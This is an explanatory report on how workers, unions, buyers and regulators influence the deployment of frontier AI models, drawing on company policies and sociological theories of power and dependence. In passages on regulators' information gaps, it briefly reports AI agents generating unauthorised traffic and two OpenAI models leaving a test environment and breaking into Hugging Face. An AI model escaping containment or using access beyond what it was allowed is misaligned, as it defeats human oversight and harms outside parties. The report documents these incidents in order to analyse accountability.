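# How workers, unions, buyers and regulators influence the deployment of frontier AI

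## Who decides how a frontier AI system is deployed

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models and decide how to release them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Deployment means making a model available for use, which includes deciding who gets it, for which uses, with which safeguards, and when to change or withdraw it. The developer has formal control over most of these choices, meaning the recognised right or the technical ability to make them. The choices also affect many other people, including the developer's own engineers, employees whose work now involves a model, public bodies that buy it and regulators with a duty to oversee it. Whether any of them can change a deployment depends first on what the decisions are and who makes them.

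### The decisions that make up a deployment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats deployment as a matter of whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available. In practice a developer decides six things:

- whether to release the model at all, or to keep it for use inside the company (internal deployment, which often comes first);
- to whom: the general public, paying customers, or a short list of approved partners;
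- through which channel: as a hosted service that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, or as a file that anyone can download;
- under which usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with the model;
- with which safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or storage of conversations so that someone can look for misuse;
- when to update the model, change its terms or withdraw it.

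A developer can answer these questions differently for models it releases together. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of the models that carry extra safeguards, has two entries for 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to approved partners.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules on catastrophic risk, two executives, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on a risk report and any deployment that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

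At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether to deploy a system, according to the company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version). A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership, and OpenAI (2025) said the committee had authority to delay a major release. These details may have changed, since OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). At Amazon, senior leadership makes the equivalent decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded Amazon's published rules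 at 10% on whether designated people can advise and challenge management, because it found no clear mention of such a role.

The companies also write the rules they must follow and apply those rules to their own models. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. Some of the edits add checks. For example, the April version gave the trust power to request outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company itself rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability, a level that requires stronger safeguards before release.

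Laws now apply to these decisions, but in most cases the developer still makes them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the framework names an Irish subsidiary as the legal provider in the EU. But OpenAI itself measures the risk, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and documents its reasons.

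### Hosted access and downloadable weights

How a developer releases a model determines how much the developer can change afterward. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. The developer can keep this file on servers and let customers send requests to the model, or publish the file.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described hosting as a way to give people a tool without the information they would need to rebuild it. Hosting allows two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away any who plan to use it that way. Modification controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to escape those limits.

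Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back, and recipients can pass them on. Partial releases tend to fail. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that its makers at Microsoft thought often produced offensive outputs. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had a working model, and the rest could do nothing with it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts hosted models, which the operator can monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire, with published ones, which send nothing back to the developer. A safety evaluation of a published model also does not carry over to the versions that other people make from it.

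Whether a model is hosted or its weights are published affects when people can successfully put pressure on its developer. If a large customer persuades the operator of a hosted model to tighten a safeguard, the operator can change what every user gets, even years after launch. If the weights are published, the pressure has to come before release, because afterwards only the organisations running the copies can change anything. Hosting also has a drawback for people trying to influence the developer, since a developer that can patch a model for everyone can also cut anyone off. Shevlane answers the objection that hosting concentrates power in the developer's hands by saying that developers could hand access decisions to others or governments could regulate them.

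### From the developer to the person affected

Many organisations get access to a frontier model through an intermediary. Suppose an insurance company uses Claude Fable 5.2 to draft decisions on claims, and buys it through Bedrock, the service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a developer's model in its own work. A claims handler works with the drafts, and the claimant receives the decision by letter.

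Anthropic's terms and two pages of cloud documentation show what the three companies can see and set. AWS's *Data retention* covers how prompts and outputs are stored. AWS also blocks model developers from the accounts where their models run. The last two rows of the table follow from the invented insurer's set-up.

| Position | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Training, test results and internal use of the model; on Bedrock, no customer prompts or outputs | The model, its safeguards, the usage policy, the conditions of access, withdrawal |
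| Cloud provider (AWS) | Prompts and outputs, which it stores for up to 30 days and may review | Whether to offer the model; whether to suspend a customer |
| Deployer (the insurer) | Its own prompts, outputs and records; the published terms | Whether to buy, which tasks the model gets, who checks the drafts, which storage terms to accept |
| Worker (the claims handler) | The claim file and the draft on the screen | The wording of a request; whether to accept a draft, as far as the employer's rules and targets allow |
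| Affected person (the claimant) | The letter | Very little, apart from an appeal or a complaint |

Some of the conditions on the insurer's use of Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic, a company it may never have dealt with. Anthropic requires that a human be able to review traffic to the model. AWS carries out the review, and the model does not work unless the insurer switches on a setting that permits it. Anthropic says such policies apply to the model on every cloud platform.

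The arrangement has also changed for existing customers. When the first Fable model launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use it only if they agreed to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that the people responsible for data governance learned of this afterwards, and that the documentation did not explain how customers would be told of later changes. By November, AWS no longer shared this content with model developers.

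Access is also withdrawn through the same route. Three days after that launch, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access (InfoQ, 2026). The cause was a US export order, under which some early testers lost access to a preview of Mythos while others kept it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. An insurer whose access is revoked this way loses its drafting tool because of an order to which it was not a party.

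Knowledge is also split along the chain. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, points out that the developer knows the model best but not the contracts, local rules or approval procedures around a particular use. Wang warns of "authority without consequence" and concludes that developers should limit what models can do, while the organisation that answers for an action should decide whether it goes ahead. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by giving deployers their own duties to assign human oversight, monitor use and keep logs. Wang has a stake in the argument because it favours a control system from Wang's earlier work, but the point about knowledge holds without that system. Wang's proposal does little for the claims handler, however, because a deployer with final authority over every decision can still give its staff none.

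### The parties with less control

A subordinate party does not control the model but is affected by its deployment or depends on the developer for access or information. The developer's own employees are subordinate in this sense, because they build the model and know its faults but all but a handful have no vote on its release. Workers at deployers use the model or lose tasks to it, usually without any contact with the developer. Their unions bargain with the employer, which puts them one or two steps away from the developer. Buyers range from banks to school districts, and what they can obtain depends a good deal on whether a competitor offers a similar product. All of these parties have something that a developer or deployer needs, which is the starting point of what the sociologist Anthony Giddens called the dialectic of control.

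Regulators can issue orders and fines, but they can still be subordinate to a developer in knowledge. The US government is also one of the industry's large customers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argues that different parties hold them, with no structure to connect them. A regulator with the authority to stop a release still has to find out what in it might need stopping.

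Regulators depend on AI companies for access to their models. By May 2026 the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, but still had no access to it. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model on its own initiative. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators were relying on what companies volunteered. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The agency did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which had been released by then.

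Regulators depend on developers for information and expertise too. Developers run most of the tests that outsiders would use to judge a system, and even their own staff can misread what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July. An outside agency could not have noticed the traffic sooner.

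Legal powers can reduce this dependence, although a regulator that formally requests information still relies on the developer to provide it. The EU's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after it judged their voluntary documents insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, also reports that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents in question.

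### A test of influence

Developers often change their terms, and parties that campaigned for a change have a strong incentive to take credit for it. A claim of influence therefore has to be checked against four questions.

1. What changed in the deployment? At least one of the six decisions has to come out differently.
2. Can the change be traced to the party? Timing alone is weak evidence. A developer's own account, internal documents or the lack of another plausible cause make the link stronger.
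3. How long did it last? Some concessions end with the next model or the next version of a policy.
4. What did it cost the developer, in revenue, delay or control? A cheap change can still be a real one, but a costly change is less likely to be something the developer wanted anyway.

An invented case shows why an announcement is not enough. A union of insurance workers asks a developer to forbid customers from refusing claims based on a draft that no human has checked. The developer publishes a statement affirming its commitment to human oversight and promising to listen to workers, and the union declares a victory. But the usage policy has not changed, no insurer has lost access, and claimants get the same letters. The union's claim fails the first question, and there is no change to apply the other three to. If the developer had added a dated rule to its usage policy and suspended an insurer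 for breaking it, there would be something to examine.

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a similar standard to companies' claims about their own controls. They want a named person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested under independent observation (or an admission that nobody has). These requirements help with the first question but do not establish who caused a change, which is often the hard part in real cases.

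From 9 June 2026, Anthropic stored prompts and outputs from its new model, Claude Fable, for 30 days, even for organisations whose existing arrangements meant no storage at all. In September it announced that it would replace this rule with new safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and their own staff review whatever the automated monitoring flags.

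It is harder to tell why Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1. Anthropic credits work with more than 100 customers and conversations with every US bank that international regulators class as systemically important. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, also attributes the change to pushback from enterprises, but notes that OpenAI had already moved to zero retention. The Stack dates a similar OpenAI policy to the month before. Customer pressure and competition probably worked together, because a bank's complaint has more influence when the bank can switch to another provider.

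It is unclear how long the change will last. The new system was due to arrive in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers got zero retention, which Anthropic may modify or withdraw. On Bedrock, it runs only to 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic charges nothing for the new system and no longer requires review by its own employees. It keeps the automated monitoring, the usage policy and the power to enforce it, and it can now sell its strongest generally available models to regulated firms that had found the old rule hard to accept.

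## How dependent parties come to have power

The banks that objected to Anthropic's storage rule could not rewrite it themselves, but Anthropic wanted their business, and OpenAI was by then offering zero retention. Sociologists studied relationships like this long before frontier AI existed, mostly in factories, offices and hospitals. Anthony Giddens argued that people in a dependent position always have some power over those above them, and Richard Emerson proposed a way to judge how much power they have.

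### Rules, resources and the dialectic of control

Giddens, a British sociologist, wanted to settle an old dispute among social theorists. Some explained what people do by the social structures around them, such as classes and institutions, and gave little credit to what people know about their own situation. Others began with individuals and their intentions and said little about what constrains them. In a 1979 essay, which *Giddens on agents and structures* (2012) quotes, he set out to connect human action with structural explanation. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), he developed his answer into a general theory called structuration.

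In this theory, structure means rules and resources. Rules are procedures for getting through social life. People have written some into laws or staff handbooks, but they follow most without being able to state them, as speakers do with grammar. Giddens divides resources into allocative resources, which come from control over material things (in the AI industry, these include chips and data centres), and authoritative resources, which come from coordinating what other people do. In *Anthony Giddens' Critique of Structuralism*, Blunden (2026) describes allocative resources as broadly economic power, and authoritative resources as power over people that comes from a hierarchy, a reputation or social standing.

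A frontier developer has a great deal of both. The insurer's claims handlers, who work from drafts that a model writes, own nothing that the developer needs. But they know which drafts go wrong, and a respected handler can get colleagues to join in sending bad ones back.

Giddens's central idea is the duality of structure. People draw on rules and resources to act, and by acting they keep those rules and resources in existence. Someone who speaks correct English uses its grammar to make a point and unintentionally helps preserve that grammar. Similarly, a handler who approves drafts after a quick glance follows the office routine and also strengthens it. If most handlers began to check the facts in each draft, that would become the routine, and the insurer would have to plan for slower work.

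Many separate actions can produce a result nobody wanted. Giddens illustrates this with a model of segregation. Someone scatters two kinds of coin on a chessboard, then moves each coin until at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. The coins end up in sharply separate blocks, even though the rule only keeps each coin out of a local minority. Dependence on an AI developer can build up in a similar way. Each department that moves its work to the same model may be choosing sensibly, but after a few years the organisation finds that it can't easily leave the developer.

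Giddens includes power in his definition of an agent. To act, in his theory, is to be able to act otherwise, by intervening in events or holding back, and so to affect how they turn out. This ability to make a difference is power in its most basic sense. People exercise it through resources, which are distinct from power itself, and they need not intend the results. Giddens concludes that every form of dependence gives subordinates some resources to influence their superiors, and he calls this the dialectic of control.

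### How much the argument proves

Giddens argues that anyone who acts could have acted differently, and so could have made a difference to what happened. Because he takes power to be the ability to make a difference, he concludes that anyone who acts has some power, and that a person who lost all of it would no longer be an agent.

Most of this follows from how Giddens defines his terms. Giddens (1982) says that the link between power and action is logical, not just contingent. He also answers the objection that many people have no choice. A shopkeeper who hands over the till at gunpoint may claim to have had no choice, but is still acting, unlike a person who blinks when something moves close to the eye. Giddens is right that social constraint doesn't work like a reflex, though some theories treat it as if it did.

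The argument is weaker when it moves from showing that people have some power to showing that they have power over a superior. A claimant whose insurer relied on a model's draft to refuse a claim can appeal, complain to a regulator or give up. Each choice has some effect, but it need not affect the developer, which has no dealings with the claimant and needs nothing from them. The dialectic of control concerns relationships in which each party depends at least a little on the other, and some people affected by a deployment have no such relationship with the developer.

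Even within a relation of dependence, the argument doesn't specify how much power the dependent party has. Giddens (1984) accepts in the book's last chapter, *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, that what subordinates can do with their resources varies very substantially from one setting to another. The claim that dependent parties always have some power is also very hard to refute, because a union that fails to limit how an employer uses AI can still be said to have had some power, but too little to win. The dialectic of control is therefore a good reason to look for resources in every relation of dependence, but it can't predict who will win.

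### Need and alternatives

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) is a better guide to how much power a party has. Emerson, an American sociologist, thought that research on power had gone wrong by looking for powerful people. Power is a property of a relationship. The same person may dominate one colleague and defer to another, so calling someone powerful means little unless we say over whom.

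Emerson defines two quantities for any two parties A and B, which can be persons or groups. The dependence of A on B rises with how much A wants something that B controls, and falls with how easily A could get it elsewhere, counting the cost of doing so. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson then sets each party's power equal to the other's dependence:

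Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Two parties that badly need each other have a lot of power over each other, even if neither dominates. Emerson calls the difference between their power over each other a power advantage. This advantage may stay hidden, because power shows only when one side asks for something the other would rather not give. A developer and a customer can get along well for years before either finds out how unequal their power is.

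A relation can change without either party doing anything to the other. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with, until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. Only the befriended child now has an alternative. Emerson predicts that this child will slowly come to dominate and that the other will say yes more often, perhaps without either understanding why.

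The weaker party can restore the balance in four ways. Suppose that a hospital depends on a developer whose model writes its discharge letters.

- It can want the service less, for instance by deciding that doctors will go on writing the difficult letters themselves.
- It can find other sources, such as a second supplier or a downloadable model that it runs on its own computers.
- It can give the developer more reason to value the relation. Emerson has in mind status, which recipients prize and which costs little to give. A famous hospital might let the developer name it as a customer.
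- It can reduce the developer's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition with other customers.

In Emerson's account, a group forms a coalition only when its members deal with another party as a single party. Hospitals that only exchange notes about a supplier have widened their network but have not formed a coalition. His historical example of a coalition is the organisation of labour.

Coalitions also explain why people in charge can't use their authority however they like. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. On this view, the colleagues of an AI company's engineers also help limit the executives' authority over those engineers. Emerson adds that the members a group values most tend to have the best prospects elsewhere,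 so they depend on the group least and will be the first to leave.

Frontier AI itself changes how much these parties depend on each other. When a model can do part of a claims handler's job, the handler has less power over the insurer, because the insurer has an alternative. The insurer also becomes more dependent on the model's developer. An employer may therefore find it easier to ignore its staff but harder to bargain with its supplier.

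*Power Definition Paradox*, a paper on Emerson's theory, reads his equation as a definition of power, which no evidence can refute. The theory makes predictions only if somebody measures need and alternatives separately from the outcome. Emerson reports two experiments in which researchers did something like this with small groups. Members conformed more when they had invested more in the group, and less when other groups accepted them. These results support both halves of the definition of dependence, although a small group in an experiment is very different from a bank and an AI company under contract.

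### A bargaining example

Economists quantify a similar idea in bargaining theory. Suppose a developer and a hospital have to agree how to share a deal worth 100 in total. Each has an outside option, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The developer's is worth 60, because it can sell most of the same computing capacity to someone else. The hospital's is worth 10, because it would have to go back to an old dictation system.

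The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties will choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. If the developer gets *d* and the hospital gets *h*, they maximise

(*d* − 60) × (*h* − 10), where *d* + *h* = 100.

Substituting 100 − *h* for *d* gives (40 − *h*) × (*h* − 10), which is largest when *h* is 25. A quicker method is to give each side its outside option plus half of the extra that agreement creates. The outside options add up to 70, so the extra is 30, and the hospital gets 10 + 15 = 25.

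Now suppose that many hospitals agree to buy together, as school districts do when they negotiate a joint contract. The developer can replace one hospital but can't easily replace them all, so its outside option falls to 20 per hospital. If a rival supplier then makes an acceptable offer, each hospital's outside option rises to 40.

| Situation | Developer's outside option | Hospital's outside option | Extra value from agreeing | Developer gets | Hospital gets |
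|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital alone | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| Hospitals buy together | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| They also have a rival offer | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The hospital's share is always half of 100, plus half of its own outside option, minus half of the developer's. Pooling lowers the developer's outside option by 40, which raises the hospital's share by 20. The rival offer raises the hospital's outside option by 30 and so its share by 15, even if the hospital doesn't accept the offer. Pooling is an example of coalition and the rival offer is an example of the search for other sources, which are two of Emerson's four ways to rebalance a relation.

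The numbers depend on the assumption that the parties divide the extra value equally. In another standard model, the two sides take turns making offers and either can walk away. If they are equally patient, they split the 100 in half unless one of them has an outside option worth more than 50. The single hospital then gets 40, because the developer can get 60 by walking away. Pooling raises the hospital's share to 50, but the rival offer adds nothing because it is worth only 40. A buyer may therefore gain little from mentioning a second supplier whose offer is mediocre.

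Both models also assume that the coalition holds. But each hospital would like the others to hold out while it signs early, perhaps for a private discount, and keeping them together takes time and money. The models assume that each side knows the other's outside option, although a developer may exaggerate how many customers are waiting. They treat the subject of the bargaining as a divisible sum, but a ban on a particular use of an AI model is hard to divide. They leave out what happens after signing, when the operator of a hosted AI model may be able to change its terms. Finally, patients take no part in the bargaining, so a hospital could win its 60 by giving up a safeguard that matters mainly to them.

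### Evidence from workplaces

In 1962 the sociologist David Mechanic argued that secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates often have more power than their rank suggests because they control access to people, information, equipment and procedures that their superiors need. They tend to have more power if they have been in the job a long time, hold a central position in the organisation, or are willing to put effort into work that their superiors find dull, and less if they are easy to replace. In one state mental hospital that Mechanic discusses, the ward attendants were able to defeat a reform because the doctors did not stay long and relied on them to run the wards, and the attendants could withhold information and cooperation. The paper draws on other researchers' studies, so it is more useful as a list of factors to look for than as a test of whether they matter.

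The French sociologist Michel Crozier did long fieldwork for *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). In a passage quoted in AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, he complained that early management theorists had seen workers only as hands. Later theorists had added feelings, but he argued that a worker also has a head and is "free to play his own game". His best-known case comes from the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, where rules governed almost everything, including who did which job and who got promoted. Machine breakdowns were the one serious event that the rules could not schedule, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. Production workers had to wait for them, and supervisors did not know enough to check their work. The maintenance workers protected this position by explaining nothing to the machine operators and making the blueprints and repair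 instructions disappear from the workshops.

Crozier concluded that power goes to people who control an uncertainty that others have to live with. The case also fits Emerson's theory well, because the factory needed repairs and could not get them elsewhere. But this kind of power lasts only while the knowledge stays scarce. A manual would have weakened it, which is presumably why the manuals vanished. The maintenance workers' power was also local, since they could make a supervisor's day easy or miserable but did not control the monopoly's plans.

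According to an account of Crozier's work in the French review La Vie des idées, people rework whatever formal organisation managers adopt and try to turn it to their advantage. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier draws on an American study by Alvin Gouldner, which found that supervisors and workers both used rules as bargaining tools, since either side could insist on a rule or agree to overlook it. If an insurer required a human to check every AI draft, claims handlers could use the rule in this way, because applying it to the letter would slow everything down.

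Philip Selznick found that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency for regional development, brought its opponents onto policymaking bodies. This gave them a share in decisions and helped the agency contain them. An invitation to join a developer's advisory council could have either effect, so the invitation alone is poor evidence of influence.

The study closest to AI is Stephen Barley's, from 1986. Barley observed the radiology departments of two hospitals as each began to use the same type of CT scanner, then a new machine. *Negotiating Agency and Control* (Gibbs, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2021) summarises his finding that the scanners disrupted the roles of radiologists and technologists and changed the power relations between them. In one department, the technologists came to make many of the routine decisions about scans, while in the other the radiologists kept more of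 them. Much depended on who already understood the new machines and on how the two groups dealt with each other in the first months.

Barley's comparison is strong evidence that a technology does not dictate how people work with it, because both departments had the same equipment. But two departments are too few to show which local differences matter most, and neither hospital changed the scanner itself. Mechanic, Crozier and Barley all describe people inside one organisation who need each other every day. Their findings suggest that claims handlers can affect how an insurer uses a model. They are much weaker evidence that handlers can affect what the developer builds or releases, since the developer may never notice what handlers do.

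### Do people ask for what they could get?

The encyclopedia entry *Giddens, Anthony* states his position that structure and agency are the same, that they come together in practice, and that structure exists only from moment to moment as people act. The British sociologist Margaret Archer objected that this merges two related but different things. If structure exists only while people act, it is hard to describe the conditions they faced beforehand. A union that opens talks about AI this month faces data centres, contracts and laws that other people put in place years ago. Archer therefore separates structure and agency in time. People act within existing conditions, and their actions change those conditions for whoever comes next.

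Giddens has a partial reply, since he accepts that structures can extend far beyond any individual's control. But Archer's sequence is more useful for tracing influence. To decide whether a buyer or a union changed a deployment, researchers have to know what each side needed and what alternatives it had before the dispute began. Without that record, they may infer that the winner was strong only because it won.

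Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) distinguishes three dimensions of power. In the first, one party wins an open disagreement. In the second, it keeps an issue from coming up for decision. In the third, it shapes what other people want, so that they never form a demand. Anthony Giddens rejected the third and preferred an earlier account by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in which power has two "faces", the ability to get decisions one favours and a bias built into institutions.

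Lukes relied on a study by Matthew Crenson of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949. Gary, where a single company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962, although the company had hardly campaigned against it. People seem to have expected the company to resist, and so did not press for a law. This is good evidence that a powerful company can prevent a demand without acting. It is less clear whether it shows that the company shaped what residents wanted, because they may have wanted clean air but thought it hopeless to ask. Governments may make a similar calculation when they fear that a company will take its investment elsewhere. Political scientists call this the structural power of business.

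A defender of Giddens can point out that people usually know a good deal about their own situation and can explain most of what they do. Giddens also held that ordinary people can come to understand any social mechanism that a sociologist can identify, and can act on what they learn. This is a good reason to be cautious about telling workers that they have misunderstood their own interests, but they may still have done so. Emerson's theory includes a process, which he calls cost reduction, that looks much like Lukes's third dimension. A weaker party that can't escape a demand may change its values until the demand no longer hurts. The relation then becomes calmer and more stable but stays just as unequal.

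Suppose an employer brings in a model that scores how fast each clerk works. The clerks object, then get used to it, and two years later their union asks only for better training, which the employer provides. An observer who counted demands and concessions would conclude that the union got everything it asked for. One way to notice the missing demand about the scores is to compare similar places, as Crenson did, and ask why clerks in one office fight the scores while clerks in another accept them.

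Blunden's more basic complaint is that Giddens never explains why people decide to use the resources they have. Giddens treats a person as the agent of one institution who keeps its routines going, but real people belong to several at once, and their motives conflict. An engineer at an AI company may also be a parent, a shareholder and a member of a profession with its own standards. Blunden thinks change often starts from such conflicts, and that Giddens therefore can't account for it. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to predict influence from resources alone. Emerson does better, because half of his definition of dependence is how much a party wants something, but he too says little about where such wants come from.

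### Applications to AI

Writers on organisations have recently begun to apply structuration theory to AI. Gibbs and colleagues extend the dialectic of control to machines, which they regard as limited agents. Giddens required agents to know something about their circumstances and to monitor what they do. Gibbs and colleagues argue that AI systems partly meet both conditions, and that people and machines therefore negotiate control between them. They acknowledge that they offer no testable hypotheses, and they take their examples from earlier research and press reports.

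One of these examples, Karen Levy's 2015 study of electronic monitoring in the US trucking industry, does concern subordinate parties. Levy found that the devices gave companies new data on drivers' performance, which companies could use to challenge what drivers told them about road conditions. Drivers responded by finding ways around the monitoring. This is direct evidence that workers can resist a system that somebody else controls, although that system was much simpler than a frontier model and the drivers changed only its effect on their own work.

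Treating the machine as the other party can also obscure who has the power to change its behavior. Gibbs and colleagues describe how Uber's software assigns rides and tracks drivers. Uber decides what the software rewards, so a driver who wants a different rule has to get it from Uber or from someone with authority over Uber, even though the software may well seem to be in charge. Likewise, a hospital that dislikes how a model behaves has to raise it with the developer.

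Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)*, propose a broader framework in which people, information technology and social structure continually shape one another. They argue that much of the resistance and dysfunction organisations see with AI comes from neglecting one of the three. They derive this explanation from earlier theory and do not test it on a set of deployments, so it remains a conjecture.

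Huang and colleagues, who work in information systems, also report the results of a 2008 review of 331 articles in that field that cited Giddens. The review, by Matthew Jones and Helena Karsten, found that most of the articles borrowed one or two of his concepts, especially the duality of structure, and often used them to describe events that a simpler theory could have covered. A simpler theory may also be enough to explain much of the influence that subordinate parties have on AI developers. For example, Emerson's account of need and alternatives is almost enough to explain the banks' success with Anthropic.

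## What outsiders can find out about a model, and what that lets them do

The banks that objected to Anthropic's storage rule could read it. Parties further from the developer often know less. In Ontario, a union asked the Workplace Safety and Insurance Board (WSIB), the public body that compensates injured workers, whether it was developing a chatbot to deal with claimants. According to the union's statement in *OCEU Launches Campaign Warning of AI-Run WSIB Future* (Business News This Week), the WSIB would neither confirm nor deny it, although independent sources had told the union that the work was under way. The union could still run an advertising campaign against AI at the WSIB, but it could hardly propose limits on a tool without knowing which claims the tool would handle or who could overrule it.

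The other ways of influencing a deployment depend on this kind of knowledge. Staff can't refuse to work on a use they have never heard of, and a regulator can't order a company to fix a fault that only the company knows about. An information right is a legal or contractual right to learn about a system or examine it. A party without one relies on leaks and on what the other side volunteers. This can happen to governments too. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

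### Five kinds of information

| Kind | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That an organisation uses or plans to use a system, and for what | How well the system works |
| Documents | Intended uses, test results, known faults, the developer's reasons | Anything the author did not measure or chose to omit |
| Queries to the model | How it responds to inputs the tester chooses | Rare failures, training data, the reasons for a response |
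| Deeper technical access | Weights, source code, behaviour with the safeguards off | How customers use the model in practice |
| Incident reports | What has gone wrong in real use | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |

If an insurer's claims handlers get advance notice in January that a model will draft decisions from March, they can ask for time to check its drafts and for realistic targets before a new routine sets in.

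Anyone with an account can query a hosted model, but rare errors are easy to miss. Suppose a model used by an insurer gets an important fact wrong in one draft out of 200. A union that tries it on 100 typical insurance claims has about a 61% chance (0.995 to the power of 100) of seeing no such error. As a rule of thumb, a tester who finds no errors in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would therefore take roughly 3,000 drafts with no errors. The insurer sees far more drafts than that, so the union would probably learn more from the insurer's error records than from its own tests.

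Outsiders with deeper access can answer different questions. An evaluator who can switch off the safeguards can find out what the model could do for someone who got around them. Researchers who have the weights can retrain the model or study its internal workings. Shevlane suggested that developers let academics run some of these studies remotely, so they can learn how a private model works without getting a copy. Publishing the weights lets anyone do this research, but it doesn't reveal everything about the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

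Counts of incidents are harder to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). But more people were also using AI and looking for its failures in 2025. The database also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't record how often the same systems worked normally.

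### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed measurement of what developers disclose. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into a model, such as data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself, its release and its effects. Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers collected public information on the other six, including Anthropic, partly using an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices.

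| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

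Part of the fall comes from the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Also, only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

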